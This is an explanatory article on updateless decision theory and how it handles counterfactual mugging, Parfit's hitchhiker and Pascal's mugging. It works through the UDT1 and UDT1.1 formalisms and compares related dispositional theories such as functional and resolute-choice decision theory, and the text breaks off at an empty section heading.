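# Updateless decision theory and very large promised or threatened payoffs

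## Choosing actions, choosing policies, and the problem of enormous stakes

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a complete rule for responding to observations, rather than choosing each action based on everything it has learned so far. The agent works out which rule would do best on average according to the beliefs it held before making any observations, and then acts on that rule. Wei Dai first described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. UDT differs most from its rivals when somebody can predict how the agent would behave and treats the agent accordingly.

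Pascal's mugging is a puzzle for any theory that weighs outcomes by their probability. A stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance he means it seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. UDT is relevant because it evaluates policies, including policies for responding to offers and threats like the mugger's.

### Utility, probability and conditioning

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before an observation. When the agent observes something, it conditions on the observation by dropping the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities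 of the rest so that they add up to one.

Suppose a buyer is offered a second-hand bicycle for $100. It is worth $200 to her if it is sound and nothing if it is faulty, so buying it would gain or lose her $100. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility. She thinks four in five such bicycles are sound, so buying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, against 0 for walking away. She then takes the bicycle for a ride and hears a rattle. She expects 10% of sound bicycles and 90% of faulty ones to rattle. Before the ride, her probability that the bicycle was sound and would rattle was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and her probability that it was faulty and would rattle was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Hearing the rattle rules out the cases without one, so the probability of a fault rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. Buying now has an expected utility of about −38, so she should walk away.

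She could also have decided before the ride by choosing a policy, a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. Of the four possible policies, always buying is worth 60, never buying is worth 0, buying only if the bicycle rattles is worth −10, and buying only if it is silent is worth 0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 70. The best policy prescribes the same actions she would choose if she waited, conditioned on what she heard, and then decided. The two procedures agree as long as nothing depends on what she would have done had she heard something else.

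Both established theories of choice use conditioned probabilities. Under causal decision theory, as Joyce formulates it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), an agent should choose the action that causally promotes good outcomes, even if performing it is a sign of bad outcomes it does not cause. Under evidential decision theory, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility given its observations and the fact that it performs that action.

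### Policies and Parfit's hitchhiker

The procedures give different results once other people respond to an agent's policy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man offers the only other driver there, a stranger, a great reward for a lift home, but can pay only on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, he would gain nothing by paying. He therefore knows that he would break his promise, the stranger knows it too, and the man spends the night in the desert.

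Parfit considered the reply that the man could decide to keep his word, since deciding to would get him home. He rejected it, arguing that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man lacks the disposition to pay if he gets home. A policy is the full set of such dispositions.

A later version, in LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, puts the traveller's life at stake. She is dying of thirst, the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions. A causal decision theorist dies because she knows that once in town she will refuse to pay, since nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. An evidential decision theorist also dies, because in town she would already see that she was safe, and paying would bring no further good news. An updateless agent compares the policies "pay on reaching town"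 and "refuse on reaching town", finds paying better, and still pays when she sees the cash machine.

Paying can be the better policy even if the driver sometimes misjudges people. If the traveller's life is valued at $1,000,000 and the driver reads her correctly with probability q, the policy of paying has an expected value of q × $999,000 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of (1 − q) × $1,000,000. Paying is therefore better whenever q exceeds about 50.03%. A traveller who pays after reaching town is $1,000 worse off than one who refuses there, but a driver who reads faces well leaves most refusers in the desert.

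### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays at least gets her life in return. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent who pays gets nothing back. Omega, an imaginary being that is completely honest and can predict people's decisions, appears and reports that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails. It asks the agent for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid out $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over $100 on tails. The agent's decision now has no other effects.

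| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once the agent knows it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 figure is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100. Paying is plainly the better policy ex ante, before the toss, but ex post, once the agent knows it has lost the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

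Nesov designed the problem to rule out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent learns of the game only when she learns the result, so she cannot bind herself beforehand, for example by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she refuses. She will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn her a reputation. Nesov also made the coin deterministic, so that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it lands the same way in almost every world and only a negligible share of her counterparts collects the prize.

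Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, although both would have agreed to if asked early enough. LessWrong classes this as dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent would commit to in advance and what it chooses in the moment. A causal decision theorist will commit to paying only before Omega has examined her, when her commitment can still affect the prediction. An evidential decision theorist who regards her choice as correlated with the prediction will commit at any time before she learns how the coin fell. Both refusals assume that the agent gives no credence to being a simulation that Omega is running to predict her. An agent who takes that possibility seriously may pay on causal or evidential grounds.

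An updateless agent pays. In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the pseudonymous contributor cousin_it explained that her decision affects both the heads-world and the tails-world, that the two have equal weight, and that learning which one she is in does not change the weights. Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor for this result to hold. With Nesov's figures, paying is the better policy if it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

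Nesov left open whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual is an example of winning. One commenter argued that it is. If Omega told people that it would have paid them $10,000 but had predicted they would refuse to pay, they would wish they were the kind of person who pays, and being that kind of person means paying when asked. Another replied that the coin has already landed and will not be tossed again. LessWrong reports general agreement that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, so the dispute is about an agent who has not committed. The hitchhiker case persuades more people because the payer herself gets the benefit, whereas here it goes to another possible self, a distinction LessWrong also records.

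The answer also depends on which other beings the agent might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed No-mega, an equally reliable being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Nothing in the mathematics favours Omega over No-mega, so any reason to favour Omega has to come from the prior.

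### Pascal's mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the sums are small and the agent trusts Omega completely. A different problem arises when the agent lacks that trust and the stakes are enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. Yudkowsky thought Pascal's original wager was easy to dismiss, because for every god who rewards believers one can imagine another who rewards atheists, and infinite values cancel easily. In his own case, which has finite stakes, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the agent refuses.

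The computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced the arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows, one fewer than in the mugger's number, mean repeating the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. That number has far more digits than the known universe has atoms.

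Such a number has a short description because the description can give a recipe instead of the digits. "A 1 followed by a hundred zeros" describes a googol. "A 1 followed by a googol of zeros" is barely longer, but it describes a googolplex, which nobody could ever write out in full. Each extra arrow is likewise a single symbol that means "repeat the previous operation".

One standard way of setting a prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, penalises hypotheses by the length of their description. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains that each bit in the shortest computer program that specifies a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million and a 332-bit hypothesis at about one in a googol. If a mugger offers to save a googol lives, an agent can reasonably answer that his story, with its higher universe and its own laws of physics,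 takes more than 332 bits to specify, so the expected gain is tiny. The same answer fails if he offers to save a googolplex lives, because the story would have to be about a googol bits long, and it is far shorter than that.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the stranger might also kill the people after taking the money, but that this possibility cancels out the threat only if the two probabilities match exactly. If refusal makes the killings more likely by one part in a googol, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything else the agent cares about. He did not conclude that anyone should pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about an artificial intelligence built to carry out such calculations literally, without the human instinct to dismiss the stranger.

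Bostrom (2009) retold the case in *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue in the philosophy journal *Analysis* that replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay many times its contents the next day. Pascal declines. When the mugger raises the offer, Pascal replies that a larger promise is less credible. He might give a one-in-a-thousand chance to being paid 100 livres, but hardly to being paid 20,000. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers happy days of life, which Pascal values without limit and in proportion to their number. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting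 the value of the wallet, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to name a single probability for every promise before hearing how large the promise will be. When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered the probability as the sum rose. If he had kept lowering it fast enough, no offer would have been worth accepting. Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem. He would assign a probability below one in 10^18 to a random stranger having such powers, and a penalty for complexity can offset stakes of that size. Stakes large enough to overcome the penalty require at least two exponentiations. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger doesn't claim magic powers. He asks for a pint of beer, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.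 Bostrom's version therefore tests whether an agent should act on very small probabilities at all. Yudkowsky's also raises doubt about whether expected utility is well defined, because if stakes can always grow faster than probabilities shrink, the sum that defines it may not converge.

### Two senses of coherence

Asking whether UDT handles such cases coherently can mean asking whether it defines a best policy at all, or whether a reasonable agent could endorse the policy it picks. UDT defines a best policy only if every policy has an expected utility, some policy has the highest expected utility, and there is a fact about what would happen under policies the agent will not adopt.

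A decision theory can give a definite answer that is still hard to accept. In counterfactual mugging, nobody disputes that a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of nothing. The dispute is over whether an agent who has already lost the toss should care. In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, paying has a definite expected surplus of 99 happy days, but most readers take this result as a reason to distrust the method that produced it. Yudkowsky's version may leave no definite answer at all, because an agent whose expected-utility sums have no value cannot rank paying against refusing.

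## How updateless decision theory selects a policy

Whether UDT gives a definite answer in a particular case depends on what the agent needs before it can calculate anything. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai approached this as a problem in program design. He asked the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives a string, X, containing all of the AI's memories and sensory input, and must return an output, Y. To work out what S should be, Dai asked what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of another output, Z.

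### Programs, histories and consequences

Some consequences of choosing Y are easy to trace, since any program that runs S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y and continue from there. A program might instead run a different subroutine, S′, that always produces the same output as S because the two are logically equivalent. Choosing Y then also determines what S′ returns, which Dai called a logical consequence. The choice has similar consequences for subroutines that only partly match S, such as one that returns only the first bit of S's output. It also affects what a predictor like Omega predicts, because an accurate prediction of S depends on what S does.

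Dai then treated the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that cares about the universe cares about how this program runs. Since the agent may not know which program describes its universe, it needs preferences about how each candidate program runs. Dai admitted that nobody knows how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs.

Dai's algorithm, S, starts from a list of world-programs, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, the programs the agent cares about. Running a program produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens in it. The vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩ contains one history for each program and describes how all the worlds turn out together. A utility function assigns a number to each such vector. S also has what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each vector is if S returns a given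 output. S needs this subroutine because it cannot deduce everything that follows from its own output.

When S receives X, it considers each possible output. For each one, it uses the mathematical intuition to assign a probability to every vector of histories, multiplies each probability by the vector's utility, and adds up the products. It then returns the output with the highest total. Dai regarded taking an expectation over mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder until someone had a proper theory of such uncertainty.

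Utility applies to the whole vector because an agent's preferences about one world may depend on what happens in another. For example, an agent might want at least one world to contain a flourishing civilisation but care much less about whether a second one does. If the agent's preferences about each world are independent of the others, as in counterfactual mugging, the utility of the vector is a weighted sum of the utilities of the individual worlds, with a fixed weight for each.

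### UDT1 and counterfactual mugging

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the algorithm out formally. Dai now calls this version UDT1. Let E stand for a vector of histories and U(E) for its utility. The mathematical intuition is a function M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world-programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is

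EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E. The algorithm returns the Y for which this number is highest. McAllister's definition takes M as given and does not specify how anyone could build it.

The observation X serves only to identify which output the agent is choosing. An updateful agent, which conditions on X, would drop some worlds from the sum. A UDT1 agent keeps them all, though it can safely skip any program its output cannot affect, because such a program adds the same amount whatever the agent does.

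Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program with the sides of the coin swapped, so that Omega asks for money on heads. The AI starts with a balance of $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction routine and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts that S would pay on "heads". The utility of a pair of histories is half the final balance on heads plus half the final balance on tails.

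| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

The table assumes a perfect predictor, so M gives probability 1 to the pair of balances in each row. The difference of 4,950 is the expected gain from paying in Nesov's original version. If Omega were fallible, M would divide its probability between the two possible balances after tails.

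The coin's probabilities appear in U as the weights on the two worlds, while M covers only what Omega's routine would return. The tails program never runs S, but it is the only world in which paying does any good, and an agent that dropped that program after seeing heads would leave this benefit out of its calculation.

### Two copies and UDT1.1

UDT1 chooses one output at a time, and Dai at first assumed that these separate choices would produce the best complete policy. He later described a case in which they apparently do not, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each know their own number and have to choose option A or B without communicating. They receive $20 between them if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

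For copy 1, the expected utility of A is 20 times the probability that copy 2 chooses B if copy 1 chooses A, and the expected utility of B is 20 times the probability that copy 2 chooses A if copy 1 chooses B. The problem is symmetrical, so there is no obvious reason for M to rate either option higher. If M assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of copy 2's choices, whatever copy 1 chooses, both options are worth 10. If M assigns a probability of 1 to the copies choosing alike because they run the same algorithm, both options are worth 0. Both copies face a tie in either case, and if their shared code breaks ties alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing.

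Dai's repair, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, a mapping f assigns an output f(X) to every input X, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world-programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of a mapping is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The algorithm finds the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility before it looks at its input. It then looks up the output that this mapping assigns to that input. A commenter on Dai's original post had already suggested something similar. In that version, the algorithm would return the entry for its input, X, from the giant table of best outputs for every input that its creator would have filled in with enough time and computing power.

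The two copies compare four mappings. Choosing A on both numbers or B on both numbers is worth 0. Choosing A on 1 and B on 2 is worth 20, and so is choosing B on 1 and A on 2. There is still a tie, but an alphabetical rule now breaks it harmlessly. Both copies do the same calculation and arrive at the same mapping, A on 1 and B on 2, and each then looks up its own number in that mapping.

UDT1 would also have solved this problem with a suitable M. Suppose M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. Each copy then makes the choice the other expects, and they collect the money. But a designer who can fit M to each problem can make UDT1 return any output, including the worst one. This solution is convincing only if some general method produces the right M without being given the answer beforehand.

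A UDT1 agent can do badly even when it correctly predicts its own choices. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent that is certain it would have chosen $10 on the other side will choose $10 now, since choosing $20 would bring nothing. It would reason the same way on the other side, so its expectation is correct, but it gets $10 when it could have had $20. The agent and its counterpart are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four mappings from coin results to choices and takes $20 on both sides.

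The improvement makes the calculation much longer. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions has 2^10, or 1,024, possible inputs. UDT1 compares only the two outputs for the input it has received, while UDT1.1 compares 2^1,024 mappings, a number with 309 digits. McAllister's formula therefore defines the best policy but isn't a practical way to find it. If there are finitely many inputs and outputs, there are also finitely many mappings, so at least one has the highest expected utility as long as every sum EU(f) has a value.

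### When UDT agrees with ordinary conditioning

For most everyday decisions, an updateless agent does exactly what an updateful agent would do. Let each world w have a prior weight p(w), with the weights adding up to 1, and suppose that the agent makes one observation, x(w), in each world. The agreement follows from two assumptions:

- The agent's policy has no effect on what it observes, so x(w) is the same under every policy.
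- The payoff in each world depends on the policy only through the action the agent takes there, f(x(w)).

Writing that payoff as u(w, f(x(w))), the expected utility of policy f is

EU(f) = Σ_w p(w) × u(w, f(x(w))).

Now group together all the worlds in which the agent makes the same observation x, and let p(x) be their total weight. Conditioning on x gives each of these worlds the probability p(w | x) = p(w) / p(x), so the same sum becomes

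EU(f) = Σ_x p(x) × [Σ_w p(w | x) × u(w, f(x))].

The part in square brackets is the expected utility of the action f(x), conditional on observing x. Each action appears in only one term of the outer sum, so the agent can maximise the total by choosing, separately for each observation, the action with the highest conditional expected utility. A positive p(x) scales the value of every action at x equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. If p(x) is zero, the term disappears and all actions at x are equally good.

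The buyer of the second-hand bicycle meets both assumptions. Her policy does not affect whether the bicycle rattles, and her payoff if it rattles does not depend on what she would have done if it were silent. Always buying has an expected payoff of 60 units, with −10 from the rattle term and 70 from the silence term, so she does best to buy only if the bicycle is silent.

Economists state a closely related result in terms of dynamic consistency, which Hanany and Klibanoff call the primary justification for Bayesian updating when agents maximise expected utility. If either of the two assumptions fails, that justification can fail too, because updating may lead an agent to abandon its best plan.

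In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after tails depends on an action the agent takes only after heads. Let g be 1 if the policy is to pay on heads and 0 if it is to refuse. In Dai's version,

EU(f) = ½ × (100 − 100g) + ½ × (100 + 10,000g).

An agent that updates and an updateless agent choose differently because of the 10,000g term, which is a payoff in the tails world that depends on what the agent would do on observing heads. An agent that updates on heads drops this term and maximizes 100 − 100g, so she refuses to pay. An updateless agent maximizes her expected payoff across both worlds, 100 + 4,950g, so she pays.

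The agreement also fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, for a different reason: the hitchhiker's policy affects whether she reaches town at all. The observation "I am in town" has a higher weight under a policy of paying than under a policy of refusing. If the driver is reasonably good at telling whether she will pay, this difference matters far more than the $1,000 she would save by refusing once she arrives.

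UDT and conditioning can still agree when an assumption fails. If Omega's prize were only $50, the policy of paying would lose $25 on average, and updateless and updateful agents would both refuse. The two methods disagree only if another party, or another copy of the agent, responds strongly enough to what the agent would do in other situations.

Suppose the mugger in Pascal's mugging approaches people regardless of how they would respond, and his later conduct depends only on whether his target hands over the money. If the expected utilities exist, an updateless agent then hands over the money exactly when an updateful agent with the same prior and utilities would. UDT can give a different answer only if the agent's policy affects something else, such as whether the mugger approaches her.

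### Learning without updating: the urn

*Towards a New Decision Theory* uses an example to show that an updateless agent can respond to evidence, despite what the name may suggest. An AI watches somebody draw balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability q that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if the ball is white, so a confident prediction scores close to 0 if correct and a large negative number if wrong.

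Dai represented the problem as a single program that takes a number from 1 to 10! (3,628,800), where each number stands for one order in which the ten balls might be drawn. The program runs S before every draw and gives it the colours drawn so far. The agent aims to maximise its average score over all the orders. The algorithm never revises a probability after a draw.

The agreement result explains what happens. Predictions do not affect which balls come out, and the score for each prediction depends only on that prediction and the next ball. The agent makes several predictions in each world instead of one, but since the scores add up, the average still splits into one term for each possible sequence of colours so far. Suppose that r of the k balls left in the urn are red. Among all the orders that begin with the observed colours, a fraction r/k continue with a red ball, so the term for this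 input is proportional to

(r/k) × log₂ q + (1 − r/k) × log₂(1 − q).

This is highest when q equals r/k, the proportion of red balls left in the urn. The best policy is to state 1/2 before the first draw, 4/9 if the first ball was red, 5/9 if it was white, and so on. A Bayesian who conditioned on each draw would state the same numbers.

In Dai's sample run, the first seven balls were red, red, white, white, red, red and red, and the AI's predictions were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The last three balls had to be white, and the AI predicted each of them with certainty. Its total score was about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same score, because the 252 possible sequences of five reds and five whites are equally likely, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and predicted 0.5 every time would score −10.

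Dai expected S to find this policy by deduction. He added that S could also use brute force to generate random functions from histories to predictions, compute the average score of each, and keep the best. Either way, the agent responds to evidence because the best mapping assigns different outputs to different inputs.

### Probability or caring

The formulas leave open what the weights on worlds measure. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai listed several interpretations he had considered or held. On the most common one, only one possible world is real, and the weights are the agent's degrees of belief about which one it is. Others are that all possible worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which world the agent is in, or that some worlds are more real than others. Dai leaned towards another, on which all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much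 the agent cares about each.

He objected to the alternatives mainly because they make the starting weights look arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains some information. An agent who has observed nothing has no reason to think she is in one world rather than another, but she cannot give infinitely many worlds the same positive weight, because the weights would not add up to 1. A prior that favours worlds with short programs depends on which universal computer runs the programs, and ignorance gives no reason to choose one. Dai also considered whether evolution could have supplied a sensible prior, but replied that evolution would itself have had to learn from experience, which leaves the question of where evolution started. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that builds partly on Dai's work, examines several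 definitions of probability and finds that they do not really work.

Arbitrary weights are less troubling if they express values, since people may value what they like. Dai conceded that this adds another hard problem to working out what anybody values. The caring interpretation also suits an extreme case from his original post, the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically. If Tegmark is right, there is no question of which world is real, but an agent can still care about some structures more than others.

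A commenter objected that, if the weights are only a matter of caring, people might as well choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Another contributor replied that people don't care that way. Somebody who became convinced that all possible worlds exist would probably not put all her money into lottery tickets, which suggests that she already cares more about worlds with simple laws.

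The arithmetic is the same on either reading, because the weights affect a decision only after the agent multiplies them by utilities. The readings differ over what an observation means. If the weights are beliefs about which world is real, an agent who sees that she has lost Omega's toss has learned that the winning world is not real, and continuing to count it seems to ignore the evidence. If the weights are degrees of caring, she has learned which world she is acting in, which gives her no reason to care less about the other. Paying Omega is then like spending $100 in one place to produce $10,000 in another that matters to her just as much.

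This makes paying easier to defend, but only for an agent who cares about worlds other than the one she sees. If an agent stops caring about the winning world once she has lost, fixed weights cannot represent her preferences, and nothing in the formula shows that she is making a mistake.

How the weights are interpreted also affects how an agent can respond to Pascal's mugger. If the weights are beliefs, she can ask whether one chance in 10 quadrillion is a reasonable estimate of the probability that he has magical powers. If they are degrees of caring, the figure describes how much she cares about worlds in which he has those powers, and she is free to care so little about those worlds that his offer never tempts her. But she would then have no grounds for saying that someone who cared about them more and handed over his wallet had misjudged the evidence.

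## Other formal theories of dispositions, and whether acting on them is rational

UDT belongs to a family of theories that judge dispositions, plans or policies before they judge acts. Philosophers began developing these theories in the 1980s, partly in response to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had published in 1969. In this problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist two-boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An evidential decision theorist one-boxes, because that choice is strong evidence that the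 million is there. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

The other standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

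### Constrained maximisers and resolute choosers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves her best given what others do, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she would get with any other disposition. He also held that acting on a rational disposition is rational.

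Gauthier's case for constraint depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose an agent recognises that she has met a constrained maximiser, and he judges her disposition correctly with probability q. If she is a constrained maximiser too, she cooperates and expects a payoff of 2q, since he cooperates only if he reads her correctly. If she is a straightforward maximiser, she defects and expects q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Constraint pays only if q exceeds 3/4, so Gauthier's test would favour defection among people who were harder to read than that.

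In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), a resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even when she could gain by departing from it. McClennen saw this as a strength of rational agents. It also protects them from money pumps, which are series of trades that each look attractive but together leave a person poorer. A resolute hitchhiker could plan to pay the driver and then do so. But in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after she has lost the toss, so she has no earlier plan to carry out, whereas an updateless agent pays without needing one.

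Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, tried to fix what he saw as important problems in Gauthier's version. His theory assesses an agent's disposition at a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the agent meets the predictor. Critics object that a predictor might base its prediction on facts from before the agent was born, when she had no dispositions. Fisher did not think intuitions about cases could decide between his theory and causal decision theory. He argued that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use a notion of rationality.

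### Strategies, functions and physical policies

In some problems, agents who follow standard decision theory one choice at a time end in a disaster that they could have avoided by binding themselves in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that this does not count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejected that defence. He proposed that an agent should choose a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an available act to every decision problem she might face, by its "cohesive expected utility":

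EU(π) = Σᵢ Cr(ICrᵢ) × Σₒ ICrᵢ(o : π) × U(o).

Here π is a strategy, o is an outcome and U(o) is its utility. Each ICrᵢ is a set of initial credences, the probabilities the agent ought to have had with no evidence. She may be unsure which initial credences are hers, so the formula weights each set by her present credence in it, Cr(ICrᵢ). The colon stands for whatever link between strategy and outcome the reader thinks matters, so the formula is compatible with both causal and evidential reasoning.

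This is close to UDT1.1, in which the agent also evaluates a complete mapping using probabilities that she does not update. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, objects that Meacham gives little reason to return to initial credences. Barnett argues that in Newcomb's problem the agent needs to reason from a time before the prediction, but doesn't need to discard her evidence. That is true of Newcomb's problem, where she has seen nothing that reveals the prediction, but in counterfactual mugging she will pay only if she disregards having seen the coin.

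*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would yield the best outcome. If a twin runs the same function, the agent expects him to do whatever she does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she therefore compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. A causal decision theorist defects against the same twin because her act has no effect on his.

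Yudkowsky and Soares represent the agent's situation with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to reason about interventions on such graphs, in which do(X = x) means setting X to x directly and cutting the arrows into it. The intervention can then change X's effects but not its causes. A causal decision theorist intervenes on her act, while a functional decision theorist adds a node for the output of her decision function, with arrows to everything that depends on it, and intervenes there. Some of these arrows represent logical connections, because the function's output does not physically cause a distant twin to act.

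Barnett wants to keep the policies and do without the logical arrows. Under policy-based causal decision theory, the expected utility of an act a in decision problem D is

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_{D,a})) × U(o),

where π_{D,a} means being the kind of agent who does a in D. The POLICY node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully represents the agent's decision procedure, such as her original source code. Two graduate students might each build an agent by copying an algorithm from a whiteboard. Both agents then get their policy from the whiteboard, so choosing that policy settles what both do. If the whiteboard said only to use a favourite decision theory, and the students happened to choose the same one, each agent would have a separate policy. A functional decision theorist would cooperate with her twin in both cases. Barnett's agent controls her twin only if they share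 the whiteboard algorithm.

Barnett also tests the principle that people should act as they would have committed themselves to act. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to a customer, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year. She can't remember whether she did, and assigns probability p to having done so. Signing up now has an expected value of 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50, so she should sign up only if p is at least one half. The best plan last year was to preregister and then sign up, and someone who followed that plan would sign up even if p were tiny. Barnett avoids this result by distinguishing policies only by the act now in question and treating the past act as uncertain. UDT can do the same if the earlier choice counts as part of the world and not as an output of the algorithm, but someone has to decide which it is.

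| Theory | What the agent evaluates | What she holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximisation | Dispositions to cooperate or defect | How others respond to each disposition |
| Resolute choice | Plans | The plan she has adopted, once she has adopted it |
| Disposition-based theory | Dispositions at the critical point | Whatever came before that point |
| Cohesive expected utility | Strategies for every decision problem | Her initial credences |
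| Functional decision theory | Outputs of her decision function | Whatever does not depend on that function |
| Policy-based causal theory | Physical policies | Whatever the policy does not cause |

### Choosing a rule and ignoring an observation

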